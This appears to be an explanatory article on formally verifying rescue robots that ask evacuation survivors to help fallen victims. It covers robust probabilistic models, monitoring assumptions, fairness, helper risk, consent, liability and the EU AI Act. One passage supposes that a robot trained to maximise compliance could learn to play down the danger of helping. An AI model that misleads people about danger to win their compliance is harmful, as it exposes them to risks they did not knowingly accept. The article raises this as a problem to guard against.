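A team that can't measure *p* exactly may still be able to say it lies between 0.25 and 0.4. A robust Markov decision process uses such ranges directly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines it as a Markov decision process in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one. The solver then looks for the strategy that does best if the worst of these distributions is the true one.

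The simplest kind is the interval Markov decision process, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each move. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), an imaginary opponent called nature picks the actual probabilities within these limits. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a survivor who agrees with probability 0.25 to 0.4 refuses with probability 0.6 to 0.75.

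The solver works backwards, much as in a timed game. In the ten-minute example, with *v* still at 0.7, the steps are:

- After two refusals, the robot calls and asks the third survivor. Nature picks 0.25, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.775.
- After one refusal, the robot asks the second survivor. Nature picks 0.25 again, and the chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.775 = 0.831.
- At the start, the same step gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.831 = 0.873.

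The plan therefore guarantees 0.873 for every value in the range, as long as the survivors decide independently. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) calls this procedure robust value iteration and notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm include it.

The robot can now detect that the plan may miss the target and search for a better one. Asking a fourth survivor raises the guarantee to 1 − 0.75⁴ × 0.3 = 0.905, and there is time to do so because the robot can ask at minute 3 and the survivor can still arrive by minute 7. Changing the order of the questions doesn't help. If there are only three survivors, a team that strictly enforces the target would have to reject every plan, even though the original one would succeed with probability 0.935 if *p* were 0.4.

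A lower limit of zero changes the problem more than a small positive one does. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval model stable if every possible move has a lower limit above zero, so nature can make a move unlikely but not impossible. If a robot has no deadline and can always find another survivor to ask, and each one complies with probability at least 0.01, somebody will eventually help with probability 1. If the lower limit is zero, nature can make everybody refuse forever. In the ten-minute example, a lower limit of zero leaves only the first responder, and the guarantee falls to 0.7.

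#### How wide should the range be?

The range for *p* can come from data, and then the guarantee is only as trustworthy as the range. Suppose 40 of 100 people comply in a realistic trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.303 to 0.503, and at the lower end the plan succeeds with probability 0.898, just short of the target. If 80 of 200 people comply, the estimate is still 0.4, but the lower end rises to about 0.33 and the guaranteed probability of success to 0.91, which meets the target.

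If the team estimates *v* in the same way, it needs a second interval, and both intervals must be wider for 95% confidence in the two together. All these figures also depend on the people in the trial behaving like the people in the emergency.

### Why a range doesn't repair a false assumption of independence

If each survivor complies with probability 0.4 but all three always give the same answer, the range from 0.25 to 0.4 is correct for every survivor. The interval calculation still gives a guaranteed minimum success probability of 0.873, but the true probability is 0.82.

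The calculation is wrong because the 0.4 chance that a survivor complies applies only before anyone has answered. Once the first survivor has refused, the chance that the second complies is zero, but the model still assigns a chance of at least 0.25 to the second survivor and then to the third.

The crowd that may be calm or frightened is a less extreme case. A refusal is evidence that the crowd is frightened, so the chance that the next survivor complies falls with each one:

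| Refusals so far | Chance that the crowd is frightened | Chance that the next survivor complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The last value lies outside the range. The guaranteed 0.873 is below the true 0.887 only by luck. For a sound guarantee, the range must contain the chance of compliance given everything that has happened so far. A range from 0.16 to 0.4 does this and guarantees 0.822. If the survivors always answered alike, the range for the second and third would have to include zero.

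Wider ranges can therefore cover dependence, but a team has to know that it needs them. Averaging compliance over many separate emergencies gives only the 0.4 in the first row. To detect dependence, the team would need to record who refused after whom.

#### Modelling the shared cause

A more direct solution is to put the shared cause into the model. Let *b* be the probability that the crowd is frightened, with the same compliance probabilities as before. The plan then succeeds with probability

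1 − 0.3 × [0.729*b* + 0.027 × (1 − *b*)]

This is at least 0.9 only if *b* is at most about 0.44. The team can now debate the value of *b*, which has a clear meaning, instead of three ranges that hide it.

Two existing approaches fit this idea. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proposes a factor model, in which all probabilities depend on a few underlying causes. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes parametric Markov chains, in which the probabilities are formulas that can share unknowns, so the model can express dependence between probabilities.

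Shared causes make the calculation harder. Robust value iteration can take one state at a time because it assumes that the worst-case probabilities for each state and action can be chosen separately, a property called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this property makes it possible to compute the best strategy efficiently. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), dropping it gives less pessimistic results but makes the problem harder to solve.

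Rectangularity can be far too pessimistic when a bad outcome in one place means a good outcome in another. Suppose that smoke has filled exactly one of two staircases, each of which is clear with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot sends one willing helper down each, so one of them is certain to get through. A rectangular model does not capture the fact that exactly one staircase is clear, and uses the worst-case probability of 0.3 for both. It therefore guarantees only a 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 probability that at least one helper gets through.

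A guarantee from the same kind of model can thus be too optimistic about a frightened crowd and too pessimistic about the staircases. A shared-cause model can correct both errors, but only for causes that somebody thought of. The robot can't see whether the crowd is frightened, so its strategy must not depend on that, just as it must not depend on a survivor's hidden identity.

### Calibration on real data

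Lestingi and colleagues plan to calibrate their models with data on how real crowds move. Such data could improve estimates of travel times and distances, but they don't record whether a survivor agreed to carry someone because a robot asked.

Even with the right data, an analyst can overestimate the precision of the results by ignoring which requests came from the same emergency. If everybody at a given fire reacts the same way, a hundred requests at ten fires amount to only ten independent observations. If people comply at four of the ten fires, the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 0.12 to 0.74, which is far too wide to support the plan.

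Calibration also goes out of date. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people's behaviour can change between morning and evening as they tire, and over months as their abilities change. Nayyar and Wagner recommend periodically repeating experiments in person to check how far a behaviour model has drifted from reality.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A robot can also check its assumptions while it works. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe runtime monitoring, in which software continuously compares the system's behaviour with its specification and can shut the robot down or switch it to a safe mode. Runtime monitoring is the lightest of the formal methods they discuss, because it doesn't require changes to the design.

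Some assumptions are easy to monitor. A dispatcher knows how many crews are free, and software can time how long they take to answer. On the day of the power cut, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests about broken traffic lights and the suspension of Waymo's service. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often.

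Compliance is much harder to monitor. Even if the estimated probability of compliance, *p* = 0.4, is correct, three refusals in a row happen 22% of the time, so they are weak evidence that the estimate is too high. It takes six in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Six slow refusals take six minutes, which is too late because the robot had to call by minute 2.

Robots that share their results can detect a wrong estimate sooner. Suppose ten robots each ask one survivor in the first minute, the survivors respond independently, and an alarm goes off if at most one agrees. If *p* is 0.4, the robots get a false alarm about 5% of the time. If *p* has fallen to 0.1, the alarm goes off about 74% of the time, soon enough for the robots to change their plans.

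FormIDEAble retrains its predictor when the accuracy falls, but whether this protects the guarantee depends on how it measures accuracy. Suppose the predictor gives a 0.4 probability that a person will comply with a request, when the true probability is 0.3. This error is enough to break the 0.9 target, but it raises the average Brier score, a measure of forecast error, only from 0.21 to 0.22. A monitor that checks for a large loss of accuracy would miss it. Comparing the average forecast with the proportion of people who complied would work better, but detecting the difference reliably would still take well over a hundred requests.

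Someone must also decide what a robot does after an alarm. For many machines, the safe mode is to stop and wait, but some of Waymo's cars blocked traffic while waiting for confirmation as a precaution. A rescue robot whose estimate of *p* may be wrong could call a first responder immediately, but if ten robots do this at once, they overload the crews again.

### Recomputing the strategy

FormIDEAble can solve a new model when the situation changes, which is useful if the robot learns of the change while it still has a choice. Suppose that first responders now need nine minutes to arrive, so the robot must call by minute 1. If it learns this before minute 1, it can ask one survivor and, after a refusal, call while it asks the other two. The probability of success is again 0.935, but the robot makes 0.6 calls on average instead of 0.36. If it learns this at minute 1.5, after one refusal, a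 call can't bring help until minute 10.5, which is too late. The robot can then only ask the two remaining survivors, and its probability of success is 0.64.

Recomputing also repeats any error in the model's structure. If the model treats survivors' responses as independent, the computed chance of success after two refusals is still 0.82. If it includes the effect of fear, the third survivor's chance of complying is only 0.16, and the chance of success is 0.748. The robot's best action is the same in both cases, but the second estimate is more useful to a dispatcher deciding which robot's victim should get the only available crew.

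## Which harms can remain when every checked rule is met?

Even if every probability in the rescue robot's model is right and its strategy satisfies every requirement written by the people responsible for the evacuation, people can still be harmed in ways those requirements don't mention. For example, a deadline doesn't limit how much longer one victim waits than another, or protect survivors from getting hurt while helping.

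### Equal deadlines, unequal waits

The predictor in FormIDEAble's tests learned from simulated evacuees, whose chance of helping depends on the age, gender and cultural cluster of both the helper and the person who has fallen. The probabilities come from *Simulating Crowd Evacuation with Socio-Cultural, Cognitive, and Emotional Elements* (van der Wal, Formolo and colleagues, 2017). An adult man helps a fallen elderly woman from his own group with probability 0.40 and a fallen adult man from another group with probability 0.13. An elderly woman helps a fallen adult man from another group with probability 0.03.

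Van der Wal and colleagues switched helping off when they compared IMPACT with an established evacuation model, so that comparison doesn't support the exact values.

This case nevertheless assumes that the values are right. It places an elderly woman in one corridor of the ten-minute example and an adult man in another, each with a robot and two adult men nearby. The woman's neighbours belong to her cultural group, and each complies with probability 0.40. The man's neighbours belong to a different group from his, and each complies with probability 0.13. A first responder is always free, survivors keep their promises, and everyone takes the longest time allowed.

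Each robot tries to make as few calls as possible, so it asks both neighbours in turn and calls at minute 2 if both refuse. Help arrives at minute 4 if the first neighbour agrees, at minute 5 if the second does, and at minute 10 otherwise. The average waits are

Woman: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.6² × 10 = 6.4 minutes

Man: 0.13 × 4 + 0.87 × 0.13 × 5 + 0.87² × 10 = 8.65 minutes

Both victims always get help by minute 10, so the deadline check passes. The man waits longer because his neighbours really are less willing to help. The model is already accurate, so better predictions wouldn't help him. Removing age, gender and culture from the predictor wouldn't help him either, since both robots already follow the same strategy.

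A team could add a limit on the difference as a requirement:

|E*σ*[*T*(woman)] − E*σ*[*T*(man)]| ≤ *d*

Here *T* is the time from detection to the arrival of help, and *d* is the largest acceptable difference between the averages. No single run can break this rule, so the solver must calculate both averages from the model. FormIDEAble's formula constrains only one probability, so the team would have to extend it.

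| Strategy | Woman's average wait | Man's average wait | Difference | Average calls for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For both, ask two neighbours, then call | 6.40 | 8.65 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| For the man, call at once and ask nobody | 6.40 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| For the man, call after one refusal while asking the other neighbour | 6.40 | 7.90 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| For the man, call at once while asking both neighbours | 6.40 | 7.14 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
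| For the woman, wait a minute, ask one neighbour, then call | 8.00 | 8.65 | 0.65 | 1.36 |

If *d* is one minute, the robot can meet the limit by calling for help for the man at once and asking his neighbours while the first responder travels. This takes about one extra call for every four such pairs of victims. A robot that skipped his neighbours because their predicted willingness to help was low would make just as many calls, but the prediction would harm the man by making him wait 0.86 minutes longer on average.

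The last strategy also meets the limit, but only by making the woman wait longer. It averages 1.357 calls, slightly fewer than the 1.360 for calling for the man at once, so a solver that minimized only the number of calls would select it. To prevent this, the team needs a second rule that the fairness limit may not increase anyone's average wait.

The team also has to decide which groups to compare. If it compares only men and women, it can miss a large difference in waits between cultural groups. A rule such as "children first" makes waits unequal by design.

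IDEA may not need these personal characteristics. No helping probability in IMPACT's table is above 0.40, so with the payoffs assumed earlier for IDEA's simulation, asking a survivor is worth at most −0.2. That is less than calling when a first responder is free but more than calling when none is. With an accurate predictor, the robot would call whenever a first responder was free and ask a survivor only when none was, whoever the people were.

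### People the robot never finds

The deadline starts when the robot detects a victim, so the robot can meet it even if the victim has already been on the floor for half an hour. A robot that never searches for victims also meets it in every run, because the deadline never starts.

*Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Public Realm* (Duca, Russo and Sangermano, 2024) gives the example of irregular migrants, who may be missing from official databases. Software that uses those records to decide where people need help may therefore overlook them. A fairness limit on waiting times after detection wouldn't reveal this, because people the robot never finds aren't counted in the averages. A team would need a separate requirement for the search, such as that the robot inspects every reachable room within a stated time, whatever the records show.

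Automation could also make rescues fairer. Duca and colleagues point out that it could allocate help by a central policy instead of the personal beliefs of whoever is at the scene. This is an advantage if the policy is fair and public, because a written rule is much easier to inspect than a bystander's prejudice.

### The risk to the person who helps

Helping can be dangerous, but IDEA's game models it as safe. With the values Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues chose, a survivor's own chance of getting out is 0.8 if they leave alone and 1.0 if they agree to carry somebody.

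Other simulations account for the time a helper loses. *Modelling social identification and helping in evacuation simulation* (2016) models the evacuation of a London Underground train of the type involved in the July 2005 bombings. In the model, people who help nobody get out faster than those who assist the injured. In a fire, those extra minutes may expose helpers to more smoke.

In the ten-minute example, suppose a willing survivor can reach the victim in three minutes through a smoky corridor, with a 2% chance of serious injury, or in five minutes by a clear staircase, with a 0.1% chance. Help arrives by minute 4 or minute 6, so both routes meet the deadline. A strategy that minimises rescue time always sends the survivor through the smoke. It would do so even if the chance of injury there were 20%, because the model doesn't include injuries to helpers.

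The designer can add the requirement

P*σ*(helper injured) ≤ 0.005

The robot then has to use the staircase, and the victim waits two minutes longer. If each minute of delay raises the victim's risk of death by more than a percentage point, a team that only adds up expected harm may still prefer the smoky corridor. But there is a good reason to limit the helper's risk separately. The helper is a survivor who was standing nearby and, unlike a firefighter, has no training, protective equipment or job that involves accepting danger.

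The limit should apply to each person's total risk instead of to each request. Someone who makes five trips, each with a 0.4% chance of injury, faces a total risk of about 2%. A robot that chooses helpers for their reliability may keep asking whoever agreed last time.

The robot may also ask some groups for help much more often than others. In IMPACT's table, an adult man is twice as likely to help as an adult woman. Suppose that one of each, both from the victim's cultural group, is near a fallen elderly woman. If the robot asks the likelier helper first, the man does the rescue 40% of the time and the woman 12%. A limit on first-responder calls makes such differences more important because it leaves more rescues to survivors. If five people need rescuing and the robot may call first responders only twice, survivors have at least three rescues to do.

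#### Can someone freely agree in an emergency?

The compliance probability includes both survivors who understand the danger and those who go because a machine sounded official. In the Georgia Tech mock fire, people followed a robot that they had just seen make mistakes. If survivors obey a rescue request just as readily, a high compliance probability may be a sign of misplaced trust, even though it raises the victim's calculated chances.

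Duca and colleagues note that people at a disaster may be under emotional or cognitive pressure, so it is difficult to treat a quick "yes" as informed consent. Asking for a signature while someone is bleeding would also be unreasonable. A better standard is for the robot to briefly describe the task and any danger it knows of, say that the person may refuse, and accept the first refusal. It should not ask children or visibly hurt people to carry anyone. These rules concern the robot's own actions, so a team can prove that its program follows them whatever the survivors do. However, the proof still depends on the sensors recognising a child or an injury.

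An honest warning may reduce compliance. In *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020), passers-by are less likely to volunteer when helping is more costly to them. In a simulation with 15 injured people, volunteers rescued everyone when the cost parameter was 0.1 but left some people behind when it was 0.2.

A robot trained to choose wording that maximises compliance could therefore learn to play down the danger. The earlier plan with three survivors misses its 0.9 target if *p* falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A team that requires warnings should measure *p* with the warning included and, if necessary, accept a lower target or arrange more first responders.

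### Should robots direct people or keep out of the way?

*Beyond Collision Avoidance* argues that legal liability and problems of trust largely rule out using robots as authoritative guides in an evacuation. A person may follow a faulty robot into danger, and trust takes time to recover after a robot fails to meet expectations. The paper calls for robots to be "passively safe", which means behaving acceptably and not impeding people trying to leave.

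They tested four ways of doing this with 56 volunteers, aged 18 to 34, in a virtual hotel. After a fire alarm, each volunteer walked down a narrow corridor with four robots in it. For half of the volunteers, the corridor had niches large enough for a robot to hide in.

| Robots' behaviour | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Pull over to the side, or into a niche if there is one | 1.29 |
| Move out along the walls | 2.25 |
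| Stop where they are | 2.91 |
| Drive out down the middle of the corridor | 3.55 |

Stopping is the industry's default, but it came third of the four options. Volunteers also felt calmer when the robots hid in niches than when they pulled over in a corridor without niches. This is good evidence that a robot with nothing useful to do should clear the way. It doesn't show that robots should never ask for help, because the corridor contained no victim and all four options were ways for robots to stay out of the way.

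The case for active robots is that people in emergencies often need information. Van der Wal and colleagues cite observations that people take up to ten minutes to respond to evacuation alarms and tend to leave by the route they know instead of the nearest exit. In the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, most people tried to get out through the familiar main entrance, which led to falls, crushing and 100 deaths. A robot that stays in a niche can't redirect people who make this mistake.

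A sensible compromise is for the robot to keep clear by default and act when it finds someone who can't move. Reporting the victim's position to first responders gives the robot no authority over anyone. Asking a survivor for help gives it some, because a frightened person may hear a request as an order. Telling a crowd which exit to use gives it much more, and one wrong instruction could endanger everyone who follows it. The evidence required before deployment should increase with the authority the robot is given.

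### Who answers for a failure that the rules allowed?

Under FormIDEAble, "stakeholders" supply the safety requirements, but Lestingi and colleagues don't specify who these are. They could be the building's owner, the fire service, the manufacturer or a public authority. The stakeholders decide whether a child goes first and how often the robot may fail. A public authority is best suited to make these decisions because it can consult the people affected and has to weigh one building's needs against everybody else's.

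A required success probability of 0.9 allows one victim in ten to go without help by the deadline. A solver that minimises calls may use most of this allowance. In the ten-minute example with three survivors, the randomised strategy saves calls by lowering the probability of success from 0.935 to exactly 0.9. Among 1,000 victims in this situation, about 35 more would miss the deadline to save 84 calls. Making fewer calls may free crews to save other people, but someone has to judge whether that justifies the additional missed deadlines.

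Duca and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse when a machine is involved in a death. Responsibility is a moral, professional or legal obligation. Accountability means having to answer for performance against a standard. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for damage.

Suppose a victim dies after all three survivors refuse to help and no first responder is free. If the robot followed its verified strategy, the engineers can show that it worked as designed, but they are still accountable for the model. Whoever set the threshold at 0.9 is responsible for accepting that some rescues would fail, and the proof doesn't justify that choice. Liability depends on the law and on whether a court finds someone at fault or the robot defective.

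The answer changes if the robot didn't call because of its randomised strategy, since the death may then result directly from a decision to save calls. The robot should therefore record what it knew, whom it asked, how they replied and which requirement led it to reject a safer action. Without this record, an investigator may not be able to tell an accepted failure from a software fault.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

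The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. It covers companies that place systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The 2024 Act has no provision specifically about robots that ask survivors for help, so their risk classification depends on what their software does.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the 2024 Act include evaluating emergency calls, dispatching emergency first response services, setting priorities for dispatching them, and triaging emergency healthcare patients.

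Software that assigns crews to victims clearly falls under the dispatch provision. A robot that only reports a victim to a human dispatcher probably doesn't, although it might if its report set the priority of the call. Survivors aren't an emergency service, so asking them for help isn't dispatch in this sense. Choosing which injured person gets medical help first looks like triage, but a rule that considers only age is less clearly triage because it involves no medical assessment.

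Biometric categorisation means using biometric data, such as facial images, to assign people to categories. A robot does this if it guesses age, gender or cultural background from someone's face. Annex III treats such systems as high-risk when they infer "sensitive or protected" attributes. EU anti-discrimination law protects age and sex, but one of the Act's recitals refers to a narrower list that includes neither, so it is unclear whether a robot that infers only age and gender is high-risk on this ground. The Act prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race or religion, so a robot that guesses cultural background from faces could come close to a banned practice. A predictor that uses only the words people say is less likely to count as biometric.

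The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates in the EU AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay to the high-risk requirements as the first change that companies should prioritise.

| Provision | Does it cover the rescue robot? | Applies from |
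|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data | Yes, if the robot does this | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people about biometric categorisation | Yes, if the robot categorises people from biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emergency dispatch | Yes, if it assigns crews or sets their priorities | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for patient triage | Probably, if it ranks injured people for medical help | 2 December 2027 |
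| High-risk rules for biometric categorisation | Yes for sensitive attributes, unclear for age and gender alone | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Possibly, if the AI is a safety component | 2 August 2028 |

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency duties were not postponed along with the high-risk rules. A robot that already categorises people by their faces would therefore have to inform them, which is difficult in a smoky corridor. The building's operator could put up signs in advance, but visitors may not read them.

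The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. The software's purpose, as set by its provider, must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Getting help to a victim within ten minutes fits this description. A provider that sold similar software only to make evacuations more efficient would have a stronger argument that the definition doesn't apply.

Another change could help a fire service check whether people of one ethnic group wait longer. This check requires data about ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

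The 2024 Act requires risk management, automatic records and human oversight for high-risk systems. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit on that risk, so it doesn't settle whether a rescue robot may fail one time in ten. Human oversight is also hard to arrange when the robot has only two minutes to call. A person could approve the priority rules and failure threshold in advance, but would rarely have time to review each request to a survivor.
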